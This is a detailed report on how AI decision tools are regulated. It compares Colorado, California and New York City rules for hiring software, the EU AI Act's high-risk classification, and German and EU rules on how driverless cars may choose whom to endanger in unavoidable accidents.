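New York's city council passed Local Law 144 in 2021, and the city has enforced it since July 2023. The law covers only hiring and promotion, and applies to tools that produce a "simplified output", such as a score or a recommendation, that employers use to "substantially assist or replace" discretionary decision-making. On its own, the phrase "substantially assist" could easily cover a recruiter who takes a ranking seriously but also considers other information.

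The rules of the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection exclude that reading. An employer meets the test only if it relies on the output alone, gives the output more weight than any other criterion, or uses the output to overrule a conclusion reached by other means, including by a human.

The weighting rule produces odd results. Suppose an employer gives the software's score 45% of the weight, the interview 50% and a work sample 5%. The score does not outweigh the interview, so the law does not cover the tool. If another employer gives the score only 30% and five other criteria 14% each, the law covers the tool even though its score matters less. The rule considers only whether the score has more weight than any other single criterion, which is a poor measure of influence when the number of criteria varies.

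The test is easy to apply when an employer writes down the weight it gives each factor, which is probably the test's main attraction. But most recruiters do not assign percentages to their impressions, so an employer can usually say that the interview mattered most, and an applicant has little chance of showing otherwise.

### One recruiter under four tests

In the next table, the recruiter uses the same software for the same 200 applicants, but she uses the ranking differently each time. The California column assumes that her company is large enough for the privacy regulations to apply.

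| How she uses the ranking | Colorado 2024 | Colorado 2026 | California | New York City |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The software rejects 150 people before she looks | In | In | In | In |
| She hires the top name without looking at anything else | In | In | In | In |
| She reads every file; ranking 40%, interview 30%, work sample 30% | In | Presumed in | Out | In |
| She reads every file; ranking 30%, interview 40%, work sample 30% | In | Presumed in, easier to rebut | Out | Out |
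| She makes and records her choice before opening the ranking | Probably out | Out | Out | Out |

The texts agree about the extremes and differ over the middle rows, where influence is also hardest to see. A recruiter who knows that the software ranked an application 170th may read it less generously, even if she sincerely believes the interview mattered more. Colorado's presumption accounts for this possible effect because it is based on her having seen the ranking, while California's test excludes it if her analysis was genuine.

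The recruiter who reads only the top 20 probably falls within all four. She used her own judgement on those 20, but the company rejected the other 180 on the ranking alone. An employer that cites her careful review of the shortlist is describing a different decision from the one that excluded most applicants.

### What follows once a tool is covered

Colorado now relies mainly on information and review. An employer must disclose that it uses such a tool, and a prominent public notice is enough. Within 30 days of rejecting an applicant, it must describe the decision and the tool's role in it, and explain the applicant's rights. The applicant can have wrong data corrected, but not a score or a prediction. She can also ask for a review by a trained person who looks at the underlying evidence and does not default to the software's output. The act requires this review only "to the extent commercially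 reasonable". Staney reports that, under the adopted rules, the employer has 45 days to complete the review and may not use AI to assist with it.

Under the Colorado Department of Law's August draft, *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), an employer or lender could not cite only its "internal standards or policies" in such an explanation, but naming a credit score and length of employment would be specific enough. As under the GDPR, a refused borrower would learn which facts counted against her, but not the reason for the cut-off.

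In California a business must tell people before it uses the tool, and explain afterwards how the tool handled their data and what it produced. It must also let them opt out or appeal to a human who can overturn the decision. Employers do not have to offer the opt-out if they use the tool solely to assess an applicant's ability to do the job, and it works for that purpose without unlawful discrimination. Many employers that use ranking tools will claim this exception. The business must also carry out a risk assessment that weighs the benefits of the processing against the risks to people's privacy, a separate duty that comes closer to addressing the value judgement itself.

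New York City's main requirement is an independent bias audit no more than a year old, with a published summary. Employers must also notify candidates at least ten business days before using the tool. The auditor compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes and ethnic groups. If it selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the women's impact ratio is 0.75. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a bad result and keep using the tool, although the figures might help someone bring a discrimination claim. Few employers have published an audit.

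### Too vague, or already too narrow?

Business groups object that nobody can tell in advance which tools Colorado covers. CCIA (2026), an association of technology companies, called the state's threshold significantly lower than California's and asked for tighter rules. Crenshaw argued in October that the presumption confused correlation with causation. If a trained recruiter independently reaches the same conclusion as the software, her agreement doesn't show that the software influenced her, and a rule that treats agreement as suspicious penalises accurate tools.

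This is logically right, and the adopted presumption no longer seems to depend on agreement. But someone has to bear the burden of proof, and the employer knows how long the recruiter spent on each file and what she looked at, while a rejected applicant does not. The presumption also determines only whether the act applies. An employer that fails to rebut it must give notices and may have to provide a review, but it has not admitted to discrimination.

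The Chamber also wanted Colorado to exclude tools that apply fixed criteria set by people, such as eligibility thresholds, because they "exercise no discretion of their own". But the employer exercised discretion when it chose the threshold. A rule that rejects everyone without a degree may exclude a greater number of capable people than a subtle ranking does. The better argument for excluding these tools is that applicants can understand a fixed rule and object to it openly, unlike a statistical score, but this holds only if the employer discloses the rule.

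The complaint about cost is harder to judge. The Chamber noted that the department had published no quantitative estimate and asked for at least twelve months between the final rules and the first duties. If 20 of the recruiter's 199 rejected applicants asked for a review and each review took half an hour, her employer would spend ten hours on them. That would matter little to a large company but more to a firm with one part-time recruiter, and Colorado does not exempt small firms. The state expects a modest programme. The act gives the Department of Law $46,190 for the first year, assuming it needs an extra 0.4 of a full-time post.

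Civil rights and consumer groups see the same history as a steady weakening of the rules. Colorado's law used to cover outputs that could alter a decision and now covers only those that do. California dropped its "key factor" wording, and New York City narrowed "substantially assist" to three situations. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital civil liberties group, complained that the city had watered down what could have been a landmark law. Colorado's new act also dropped the duty of reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination, the mandatory risk programmes and the annual impact assessments (Holland & Knight, 2026). In October, EPIC, an American privacy group, and two other organisations asked the attorney general for stronger rules.

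Supporters of the compromise can answer that the broad act of 2024 protected nobody, because it never took effect. Discrimination law also still applies in full. The 2026 act divides liability between developer and deployer according to their fault, and voids contract terms that would make one party pay for the other's discrimination. A software company therefore cannot use its standard contract to make an employer pay its share of the liability for a biased ranking.

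This answer is only partly convincing. The abandoned impact assessments would have made companies look for problems every year, whereas a discrimination claim depends on an applicant suspecting something. The new notices may help with that, but only the attorney general can enforce them. Until 2030 a company can usually avoid action by correcting a violation within 60 days.

### Federal attempts to override state AI laws

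No federal statute overrides these laws as of December 2026. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. In December 2025 President Donald Trump signed an executive order that criticised Colorado's act by name. In it, he told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department to identify laws it considered too onerous. He also threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states with such laws.

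An executive order of this kind cannot repeal a state law. To pre-empt state law, the federal government needs an act of Congress, or a valid rule made under one, that conflicts with the state law or leaves no room for state law on the subject. An order can still make a state law expensive to keep, and Goodwin lists the administration's efforts among the concerns that led Colorado to rewrite its act.

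The more immediate obstacle in Colorado is xAI's lawsuit. A court order has suspended enforcement until two weeks after the judge rules, according to Staney. Employers' duties under the act are still due to begin on 1 January 2027, although the attorney general cannot yet enforce them. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) mentions that the litigation could delay that date.

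## Uses listed as risky: the EU AI Act

Whether Colorado's act covers a tool that ranks job applicants depends on how the recruiter used it, but under the EU AI Act it depends on what the provider made the tool for. EU legislators listed uses that they thought could endanger health, safety or fundamental rights. A system intended for a listed use is normally "high-risk", so the Act's main duties apply to it. The recruiter who records her choice before opening the ranking is outside the American laws, but her tool would still be high-risk in Europe.

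### The case for deciding in advance

If 500 employers buy the same ranking tool and each receives 200 applications, the provider's idea of a good employee affects up to 100,000 people. An authority could investigate how far each recruiter relied on the ranking, but by then the applicants would have lost the jobs. Requiring the provider to test the tool before selling it is quicker, and it also helps applicants whose recruiters would never admit they relied on the ranking.

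A list is also easier to plan around. A provider knows from the start that it is building software for hiring, but cannot know whether its customers will read every candidate's file or just hire the top-ranked candidate. Deciding which uses deserve scrutiny is itself a value judgement, and with a list, elected legislators make it openly and before any company has a product to defend. Legislators included recruitment because it is the main way into the labour market and employers hold most of the power and information, according to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026).

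The drawback of listing types of use is that decisions of the same type can differ greatly in importance. Recruitment, for example, includes both hiring a surgeon and hiring someone to stack shelves on Saturdays.

### Banned practices

Classification starts with Article 5, which prohibits some uses. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists nine, eight of which have been banned since February 2025: harmful manipulation, exploiting people's vulnerabilities, social scoring, predicting whether an individual will commit a crime, scraping images indiscriminately to build facial recognition databases, recognising emotions at work or in education, deducing certain protected characteristics from biometric data, and identifying people remotely in real time in public places for law enforcement. Some bans have exceptions. For example, the police may use real-time identification to search for missing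 persons.

Here the legislators made the value judgement themselves. The Act allows employers to read their employees' emotions only for medical or safety reasons, so they cannot justify it by claiming that it makes the team more productive. But the ban's scope depends on the technical definition of biometric data, which includes facial expressions and the rhythm of someone's typing but not the words they use. A hiring tool that looked for excitement in applicants' faces during video interviews would therefore probably be illegal, while one that looked for it in their cover letters would not fall under this ban.

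The ninth prohibition, which has applied since 2 December 2026, covers AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material, or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their explicit consent. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the omnibus that amended the AI Act in July, added it. A provider breaks the rule if it intends its system to produce such material, or if that result is reasonably foreseeable and reproducible and the provider has not taken reasonable and adequate measures to prevent it. A company therefore cannot avoid the prohibition just by calling its product a general photo editor. For most high-risk uses, by contrast, the classification depends on the purpose the provider intends, not on foreseeable misuse.

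### Products with a safety role

An AI system that is not banned can be high-risk in two ways. The first, under Article 6(1), applies to products that already have to meet EU safety law, such as lifts and medical devices. An AI system is high-risk if it is such a product, or a safety component of one, and an independent body has to assess the product before it goes on sale. Software that guides a surgical robot is a typical case.

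The omnibus narrowed the meaning of "safety component". A component now has a safety function only if its intended purpose, which the provider determines, is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. Systems that serve only convenience, efficiency or similar purposes do not count. However, the legislators kept a second criterion, under which a component also qualifies if its failure would endanger health and safety, whatever its intended purpose. This seems to limit providers' ability to avoid the rules through how they define a component's purpose.

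A lift might contain two AI systems. One detects people in the doorway and is a safety component because its purpose is safety. The other predicts where passengers will be waiting, to shorten queues. Although it operates inside a regulated product, it is not a safety component unless a fault in it could create a danger, such as making the lift move with its doors open. If the authorities apply this second criterion seriously, the provider's purpose decides only the cases in which a failure would be harmless.

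### Why cars fall outside the direct duties

The AI Act does not apply in full to driverless cars, although they seem an obvious candidate for Article 6(1) because their software can kill people. Before a car may be sold, its design already needs type-approval, an official certification that it meets technical rules. Applying the whole Act as well would have put the same braking software under two sets of rules and possibly two authorities. Legislators avoided this by dividing the product laws in Annex I into two groups. The Act's duties apply directly to products in Section A, such as lifts and medical devices, but mostly not to those in Section B, which contains the laws on vehicles, aircraft, ships and trains.

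Article 2(2) exempts high-risk systems in Section B products from nearly all of the Act. The main provisions that still apply are the classification rule, a new article on testing in real-world conditions, and provisions requiring the Commission to take the Act's requirements into account when it writes vehicle rules. The driving software can therefore be classified as high-risk even though its manufacturer has no direct duty under the Act to manage its risks or check its training data. The legislators expect vehicle law to adopt corresponding requirements, but only "in due course".

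The omnibus also moved machinery from Section A to Section B, so factory robots will be in the same position as cars, except that the Commission has to write equivalent requirements into machinery law by August 2028. Software used as a safety component in road traffic management is on the Act's other list, so the Act may apply duties directly to a city's traffic control system but not to the cars it directs.

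### The list in Annex III

The second way to become high-risk is through Annex III, which covers eight areas.

| Area | Examples of listed uses |
|---|---|
| Biometrics | Identifying people at a distance; recognising emotions where this is not banned |
| Critical infrastructure | Safety components in road traffic or in water and electricity supply |
| Education | Deciding on admission; marking; detecting cheating |
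| Employment | Filtering applications; promotion and dismissal; monitoring performance |
| Essential services | Eligibility for benefits; credit scores; life and health insurance pricing; prioritising emergency calls |
| Law enforcement | Assessing the reliability of evidence or the risk of reoffending |
| Migration and borders | Examining asylum and visa applications |
| Justice and democracy | Assisting judges; influencing elections |

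The annex lists only specific uses within its eight areas. In employment, software that monitors a company's reputation among jobseekers is not listed because it has no part in choosing anybody.

Whether a system is meant for a listed use depends on its intended purpose, which the Act defines as the use the provider specifies in its instructions, sales materials, statements and technical documentation (consolidated text in Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). A provider cannot rule out recruitment by writing "not for recruitment" in its terms of service if it also advertises the product to recruiters. The European Commission would look at all the materials together. If they present a system as suitable for any office task and do not consistently exclude high-risk tasks, it would treat those tasks as intended uses too.

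### The exemption for minor tasks

The Commission's 2021 proposal classified every system with a listed use as high-risk. Parliament and the Council later added an exemption in Article 6(3) for systems that do not pose a significant risk of harm because, among other things, they do not "materially influence" the outcome of a decision. Colorado's legislators later chose the same words. To qualify for the EU exemption, a provider has to show that its system meets at least one of four conditions, but does not have to measure influence directly.

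The first condition covers narrow procedural tasks, such as converting documents to another format or detecting duplicates. The second covers improving the result of a completed human activity, such as the wording of a letter, without changing the rights or economic position of the people concerned. The third allows a system to detect patterns in past decisions or departures from them, such as a teacher suddenly marking more harshly. The system can prompt a person to reconsider a finished assessment, but cannot replace or influence it without proper human review. The fourth covers preparatory tasks for an assessment, such as finding the legal provisions relevant to a benefit claim, but not making a recommendation on the claim itself.

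Meeting one of the four conditions is enough, even if some risk remains. But the European Commission wants providers to read the conditions narrowly, because they are exceptions to rules that protect fundamental rights. It would not treat scoring files, ranking them or labelling them "useful" or "less useful" as a procedural task, because each involves a "value judgement" about information relevant to the decision.

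Official guidance on AI rarely uses the phrase "moral choice", and it only partly helps to identify such choices here. For example, the Commission accepts that software that flags incomplete forms for return to the applicant may be performing a procedural task. But somebody must decide how strict the software should be. A strict setting saves officials time but delays people who struggle with forms, so it trades one group's interests against another's, even though the software doesn't evaluate anyone.

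The exemption never applies to profiling, which means automatically evaluating people from their personal data. A system that does this for a listed use is always high-risk. Grouping people by age or height is not necessarily profiling, but drawing conclusions about them from those facts is. Evaluating a person is therefore decisive under the AI Act, although Article 22 of the GDPR no longer requires it. This limit matters more in practice than the wording of the four conditions, because most software that could seriously harm an applicant does so by evaluating her.

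### One hiring tool at every step

Annex III lists systems intended to analyse and filter job applications or to evaluate candidates, and the recruiter's ranking software does both. The software does not infer emotions or do anything else that Article 5 prohibits, and Article 6(1) does not apply because the software is not part of a product such as a lift or a medical device.

The provider might then claim the exemption. Ranking is not a narrow procedural task, and the recruiter has not yet completed any work that the software could improve or check. The ranking is also more than preparation, because it indicates which applicants she should prefer. Even if the tool met one of the conditions, it would still be high-risk because it profiles people by predicting how well they will work.

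Small changes in what the tool does lead to different answers. The table is based mostly on examples from the Commission's draft.

| What the hiring software does | Classification | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Infers emotions from applicants' faces | Probably banned | Emotion recognition at work |
| Ranks applicants by suitability | High-risk | Evaluates and profiles them |
| Confirms that a lawyer is a member of the bar | Exempt | Narrow procedural task |
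| Puts information from CVs into a searchable database | Exempt | Procedural or preparatory task |
| Audits finished hiring decisions using anonymous data | Exempt | Detects patterns afterwards |
| Does the same, but also evaluates individual recruiters | High-risk | Profiles the recruiters |
| Helps an applicant improve her own CV | Not listed | The employer has no control over it |

The database example shows how hard the conditions are to tell apart. The Commission describes the software as performing a narrow procedural task, but cites the paragraph on preparatory tasks. The result is the same either way, and what recruiters can do with the database matters more. If a search for "ten years' experience" hides everyone with nine, the software starts to work as a filter, and a filter is high-risk when it restricts applicants' access to a job.

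### What the draft guidelines add

The Act required the Commission to publish guidelines on classification by 2 February 2026. It missed that date and published drafts on 19 May. The consultation on them closed on 23 July, according to the law firm Arendt's *AI Act* calendar. *EU AI Act high risk classification 2026*, a guide by the compliance company Secure Privacy, reports that the Commission intends to adopt the final text by the end of 2026. The Commission does not appear to have done so by early December, and its own page from May offers only the drafts. The final version will not be binding, since only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but national authorities will probably start from it.

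In its draft, the Commission states that human involvement "has no effect" on whether a system with a listed use is high-risk, because a person at the end of the process cannot change what the system is for. A loan officer who genuinely studies each file takes the bank outside Article 22 of data protection law, but the bank's credit-scoring system is still high-risk under the AI Act. One of the resulting duties is to have a person supervise the system.

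A provider can refer to the role of humans to show that the system's own task is only procedural or preparatory, or only improves finished work. If officials assess every benefit claim themselves and use the software just to look up regulations, that helps explain why the software's contribution is minor. But adding an instruction that a human must approve the result does not make a ranking tool exempt.

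This approach treats careful and careless employers alike. A recruiter is using a high-risk system whether they read all 200 files or hire the first name on the list. Ignoring the difference does little harm, though, because most of the duties fall on the provider, which sells the same product to both kinds of employer. A rule that rewarded human involvement would encourage providers to promise more of it than their customers have time for.

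The draft also prevents companies from splitting a risky system into harmless-looking parts. Suppose an employer connects one program that extracts qualifications from CVs, a second that compares them with the vacancy, and a third that drafts invitations to the 20 closest matches. The first would probably be exempt on its own, but the European Commission would treat all three as a single high-risk system because together they materially influence who gets an interview. The same applies to "agentic" systems, in which AI programs coordinate to carry out a series of linked actions, if those actions jointly serve a listed use. A component is excluded from the high-risk system only if it is genuinely separable and does not feed results into the decision.

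That is a sensible reading, but it may surprise the employer. Under Article 25, a company that gives an existing system a new, high-risk purpose can become its provider and take on all the provider's duties. A firm that connects three ordinary office programs to sort applications might not realise that this has happened. The original provider must then supply the necessary information and technical access, which the omnibus describes in more detail, unless it had clearly specified that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one. Cautious software companies will presumably all do so, and the new provider may therefore get little help. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on these responsibilities.

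### What high-risk status requires

The provider of the ranking tool will have to identify and reduce the tool's risks throughout its life, use suitable training data and examine them for bias, and document how the tool works. The provider must also design the tool to keep logs, be accurate and secure, and allow human oversight, and must give employers usable instructions. It has to check that the tool meets these requirements before selling it, then monitor how the tool performs and report serious incidents.

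A company cannot easily test whether its tool disadvantages an ethnic minority without knowing who belongs to that minority. The Act therefore allows providers of high-risk systems to process sensitive data to test for bias when nothing else would work, subject to strict conditions. The omnibus extended this permission to deployers and to providers of other AI systems, but did not require them to look for bias.

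An employer that uses the system has fewer duties. It must follow the instructions, assign competent people to supervise the system, monitor its operation and keep the logs it controls for at least six months. It must also tell applicants that it uses the system to help decide about them. A rejected applicant can ask the employer to explain the role the system played and the main elements of the decision.

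Under Article 27, only some deployers must assess a system's effects on fundamental rights before they first use it. The duty applies to public bodies and to private organisations that provide public services, such as health care or education. It covers all their Annex III systems except those for critical infrastructure. It also applies to any company that uses AI to assess people's creditworthiness or to set prices for life or health insurance. A town council that uses AI to rank job applicants will therefore need an assessment, but a supermarket chain that uses it to rank 50,000 applicants a year will not. This difference is hard to justify by the effect on applicants, because private employers can also have great power over people's lives.

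The assessment must describe how and how often the organisation will use the system, who it is likely to affect, what harm it could cause, how humans will supervise it and what will happen if something goes wrong. The invented lender, whose cut-off of 600 turns away 225 people who would have repaid, would have to consider wrongful refusals as a possible harm. This is the closest the Act comes to requiring a lender to examine its own value judgement. But Article 27 sets no limit on wrongful refusals, and the lender can complete the assessment without changing its cut-off.

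Deployers will have to send the results of their fundamental rights impact assessments to the market surveillance authority. The European Commission published a draft questionnaire for this purpose on 16 November 2026 and will accept comments until 15 January 2027 (*Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*). The duty's effect may depend on whether the final form requires figures or allows organisations to describe their safeguards in general terms.

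### The postponement

None of these high-risk duties applies yet. The omnibus postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for products.

The main reason was that companies lacked technical standards to follow. A company that complies with an official harmonised standard is presumed to meet the corresponding requirements of the Act, which makes standards very valuable to providers. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), and the timeline has since been updated. The first standard, on quality management, appeared in October 2026, and the others were still in development.

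The delay also draws attention to who writes the standards, which may settle practical questions with moral consequences, such as how a provider should test a hiring tool for bias. Legislators chose the listed uses in public, but committees that few applicants or borrowers have heard of will decide much of what providers must do about them. On 27 November, Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho asked the Commission to make the standard-writing process more transparent, according to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

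Many systems will remain exempt from the high-risk requirements even after the new dates. A provider that lawfully sells one copy of a ranking tool before the rules apply can keep selling the same model to new customers without complying, as long as it does not significantly change the design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. The exception spares companies from rebuilding products they designed under the old rules, but it also rewards those that launch early and leave a flawed design unchanged.

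### Too much regulation, or too many gaps?

The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo has argued that the Act over-regulates, and the list gives this criticism some support. The Commission considers a system high-risk if an online platform uses it to rank self-employed people for small household jobs, because the ranking affects their livelihoods. The platform might have to meet much the same requirements as the provider of a system that helps decide asylum claims. A start-up with five employees will find this harder than a large company, and might drop the product or launch it elsewhere. Customers would then lose a service that could have been fairer than word of mouth.

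In the omnibus, the European Union acknowledged that the burden of compliance was "heavier than expected" and that the old definition of a safety component risked making too many systems high-risk. It responded with the later dates and simpler documentation for smaller companies. But it blamed the burden largely on missing standards and late preparations by national authorities, rather than on the length of the high-risk list. Nobody can yet measure what the high-risk duties cost, because no company has had to comply with them.

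Other critics think the Act covers too little. In 2023, more than 100 civil society organisations urged legislators to remove the exemption for minor tasks. They considered it a loophole, partly because providers decide for themselves whether they qualify. In the final text, the rule on profiling addresses some of this concern by keeping most tools that evaluate people within the Act. Much of what remains exempt is software for scheduling interviews or filing documents. A dishonest or careless provider can still misclassify its product, but it could also do so without the exemption, by misdescribing the product's purpose.

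The gaps in the list are harder to defend. Software that chooses tenants for a private landlord is listed only if it also assesses their creditworthiness, even though losing a home can matter more than losing a weekend job. Colorado's law includes housing. Some business loans are also left out. A baker who personally guarantees a loan to her company could lose her savings, but the European Commission considers the assessment of her creditworthiness to be outside the list because the company is the main beneficiary.

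Both criticisms can be true, because a list can include the household-jobs platform and still leave out the landlord. Both errors come from deciding by category, and making the list shorter or longer would not remove them. Legislators can still correct particular mistakes. The Commission must review Annex III every year, and it can add a use without new legislation if the use falls within one of the eight areas and is at least as risky as those already listed. Choosing tenants might qualify as access to an essential private service. A use outside the eight areas would require new legislation.

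## Choices between lives: the German and EU rules for driverless cars

The AI Act leaves driverless cars largely to vehicle law, where German and EU lawmakers have written a moral rule into the technical requirements. In a dilemma situation, where an accident is unavoidable and every available manoeuvre harms someone, the car may not choose between people by age, sex or other personal characteristics.

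### The case for deciding before the accident

Without such a rule, a manufacturer could program its cars to save as many years of life as possible. A car that had to hit either a girl of eight or a man of 80 would always hit the man. The manufacturer could also program its cars to minimise the company's costs. The compensation owed to a victim's family often depends on the victim's income, so these cars would hit a cleaner rather than a surgeon.

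Supporters of a statutory rule think comparisons like these are wrong no matter how many lives they save, because they treat some people as worth less than others. They also argue that a company has no authority to make such comparisons for pedestrians who never agreed to them. A human driver who swerves within half a second hardly chooses, but engineers have months to think, and every car of the model follows their decision. Supporters therefore think a legislature that objects to a comparison should say so before anyone programs it.

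### What section 1e requires

Germany's Act on Autonomous Driving of July 2021 added section 1e to the Road Traffic Act. It covers vehicles that drive themselves within approved areas and have a human "technical supervisor" who can switch the system off remotely. Section 1e(2), number 2, requires the vehicle to have an accident-avoidance system designed to avoid and reduce harm. If every option would harm some legally protected interest, such as life, health or property, the system must consider the importance of each and give human life the highest priority. If every option would endanger a human life, the system may not weigh the lives by personal characteristics.

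*The German Act on Autonomous Driving* (Kriebitz, Max and Lütge, 2022) reproduces the German wording of the last requirement, which refers to endangering lives. The requirement can therefore apply even when nobody is certain to die. This makes it much more useful, because a car can rarely predict with certainty that a collision will be fatal.

The priority for human life settles a choice between hitting a pedestrian and hitting a parked car or a dog. Read literally, it also settles harder cases. German law treats life and health as different interests, so a car that had to either kill one person or break the legs of five should apparently injure the five.

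A 2022 ordinance added that if a self-driving car can protect its occupants only by endangering other people, it may not rank those people's protection below that of the occupants. A Mercedes representative had earlier suggested that the company's self-driving cars would put occupants first, which carmakers have an obvious commercial incentive to do because they sell cars to those occupants.

### From hijacked aircraft to the Ethics Commission

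The reasoning behind the German rule owes much to a court case about hijacked aircraft. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Germany passed a law that allowed the air force to shoot down a hijacked passenger aircraft if the hijackers meant to use it as a weapon. The Federal Constitutional Court struck down this power in February 2006, partly because the constitution did not let the armed forces use military weapons in this way. Its more famous reason was that killing innocent passengers to save people on the ground would violate the passengers' human dignity. The state would be treating them as mere objects, even though they probably had only minutes to live. The court found that shooting down an aircraft with only the attackers on board would not violate human dignity.

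In 2017 an Ethics Commission set up by the federal transport minister applied similar ideas to cars. Udo Di Fabio, a former judge of the same court, chaired it. Rule 7 of its report gives human life priority over animals and property, and rule 9 strictly prohibits any distinction by personal features such as age, gender, or physical or mental constitution. Both ideas are now in section 1e.

Rule 9 also prohibits offsetting victims against one another, which means sacrificing some people to save others. Under the rule, general programming to reduce the number of injuries "may be justifiable", and those who create traffic risks must not sacrifice people who are not involved.

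These statements are hard to combine, and the commission's members disagreed about how to do it. Their report includes an argument for counting victims. If a program lowers the risk to every road user equally, it is in everyone's interest before anyone knows who the victims will be. But the commission refused to conclude that a car may kill one person to save several. It left open a possible exception for people who are all already in danger. If a car is about to hit three people and can avoid this only by steering into one of them, that might be permissible.

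Parliament put the ban on personal characteristics into the statute but left out the ban on offsetting victims against one another and the sentence about reducing the number of injuries.

### One pedestrian or another

Suppose a driverless taxi's brakes fail in a narrow street. An eight-year-old girl is standing on the left and an 80-year-old man on the right. There is no room to pass between them, and the car would be equally likely to kill whichever one it hit.

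Many people would want the taxi to spare the girl. In the Moral Machine survey, which Edmond Awad and colleagues published in 2018, more than two million visitors to a website made about 40 million decisions about pairs of accidents like this one. They mostly chose to save the larger group and the younger person, although the preference for the young was much weaker in a group of mostly Asian countries.

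Under section 1e the girl's age cannot count, even though counting it would be popular. One reason to be careful with popularity is that the survey's participants also tended to favour people of higher social status. They were volunteers, many of them young men, and nobody asked them to defend their answers. But a preference for the young can rest on more than prejudice. The man has already had the decades that the girl would lose, and some philosophers consider that a fair reason to save her. The German legislature rejected this reason for cars, probably because the state would otherwise have to declare that citizens have a weaker claim to protection as they age.

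The rule prohibits one reason for choosing but leaves the manufacturer to decide what to program, for example that the taxi stays on its course or takes the path with the lower impact speed. Either would be lawful if the car applied it regardless of who was standing where.

The case is harder when one pedestrian is frailer than the other. If the taxi would strike either at the same speed, but the man of 80 would have a 40% chance of dying and a woman of 20 only a 10% chance, a program that minimised deaths would always hit the woman. In 100 such accidents about ten people would die, compared with about 25 if the car ignored age and hit each of them half the time. The duty to reduce harm favours minimising deaths, but the car could do this only by estimating the man's age and giving him more weight because of it. The ban on personal characteristics probably prevails because it is more specific,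 although on these invented figures about 15 more people would die.

Kriebitz and colleagues point out that the act never defines "personal characteristics", and they doubt whether obeying the law is one. Suppose the taxi must hit either someone crossing against a red light or someone waiting correctly. A manufacturer could argue that jaywalking is an action, unlike age or ethnicity, so it may program the car to count jaywalking against a pedestrian. That reading is possible, but it would make death the penalty for a minor offence, and the offender might be a child chasing a ball. The commission's protection for people who are not involved would be a better basis for sparing someone on the pavement, because it does not require a judgement of guilt.

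### One pedestrian or five

Now the taxi is heading for five people. If it swerves, it will hit one person who was in no danger.

Section 1e seems at first to favour swerving, because the system must reduce harm and one death is less harm than five. The ban on personal characteristics does not obviously rule this out, because being one of the five depends on where someone is standing, not on who they are. Parliament also knew of the commission's ban on setting off victims against one another and did not adopt it.

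But German courts must interpret statutes in light of the constitution, and most German legal scholars think human dignity strictly prohibits weighing lives by number. Parliament may have left the ban out because it thought the constitution already contained it. Kriebitz and colleagues, who include Christoph Lütge, a former member of the Ethics Commission, find it plausible that the act follows this Kantian view. They still want a clear statement in law, and they don't want the question left to companies, which they say lack the moral legitimacy to settle it.

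The legal scholar Lando Kirchmair criticizes the act more strongly. He argues that it leaves manufacturers to decide how a car should choose between lives, although the state has a duty under Article 2 of the European Convention on Human Rights to protect life on the roads. If five people are in a car's path, staying on course lets them die, and swerving kills someone else. Even if cars chose at random, more people would die over time than if they always spared the larger group. The state has to justify whichever program it permits, even if the law doesn't prescribe one.

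Kirchmair also considers the hijacking case a poor guide, because shooting down an aircraft is a targeted killing of known people, whereas a driverless car's choices involve probabilities and all road users share the risk of an accident. He suggests asking what road users would choose if none of them knew which group they would be in. Suppose six people know that five of them will be in the taxi's path and one beside it, and each is equally likely to be in any position. Each has a five-in-six chance of being hit if the taxi stays on course, one in six if it swerves, and one in two if it chooses at random. All six would therefore have reason to choose the taxi that swerves.

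This argument is persuasive if the risks are equal, but they may not be. Someone who usually cycles alone will more often be the single person than one of the five, so a policy of protecting groups could make her less safe while helping people who walk to school together. The commission's argument for counting lives depended on programming that lowered everyone's risk equally, which this program may not do. Supporters can correctly reply that nearly everyone is sometimes in a group and sometimes alone, but this does not show that the lone cyclist gains overall.

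Defenders of the act's silence can also cite the commission's rule 8, which held that genuine dilemmas depend too much on the actual situation to standardise in advance. The commission accepted that a driver who kills one person to save several acts unlawfully but may not be culpable. A court can excuse such a driver afterwards, having heard how little time there was. If a statute required cars to do the same, the legislature would be ordering the killing in advance, which is much harder to excuse.

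Counting people can also give the wrong answer. If the taxi brakes hard and stays on course, it might hit the five so slowly that each has a 10% chance of dying, an average of 0.5 deaths. If it swerves, it might lose grip and hit the one person with a 60% chance of killing her, an average of 0.6 deaths. Even someone who only wanted to minimise deaths should then stay on course towards the five. Kirchmair accepts that cars will not be able to predict injuries this precisely in the near future, though they may well be able to count people.

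Kriebitz and colleagues add that such cases are not yet urgent while driverless vehicles operate only in limited areas. That is a fair reason for a legislature to wait, but it will weaken as fleets grow. Meanwhile, the manufacturer has to give the car some response to a group of five, and the law does not specify which response is permissible.

### The EU's version of the rule

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets the rules for type-approval of the driving systems of fully automated vehicles. Its Annex II contains a clause very close to the German one. If a risk to one human life or another is unavoidable, the system "shall not provide for any weighting on the basis of personal characteristics". The next clause prohibits ranking people outside the vehicle below those inside it.

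The table compares the answers under both sets of rules.

| The car must endanger | Germany | EU type-approval |
|---|---|---|
| A pedestrian or a dog | The dog | The dog |
| A child or an older adult | Age cannot count | Age cannot count |
| Its passenger or a pedestrian | The passenger may not come first | The passenger may not come first |
| A jaywalker or a pedestrian obeying the rules | Unclear | Unclear |
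| One pedestrian or five | Unclear; the constitution may prohibit counting | Unclear |

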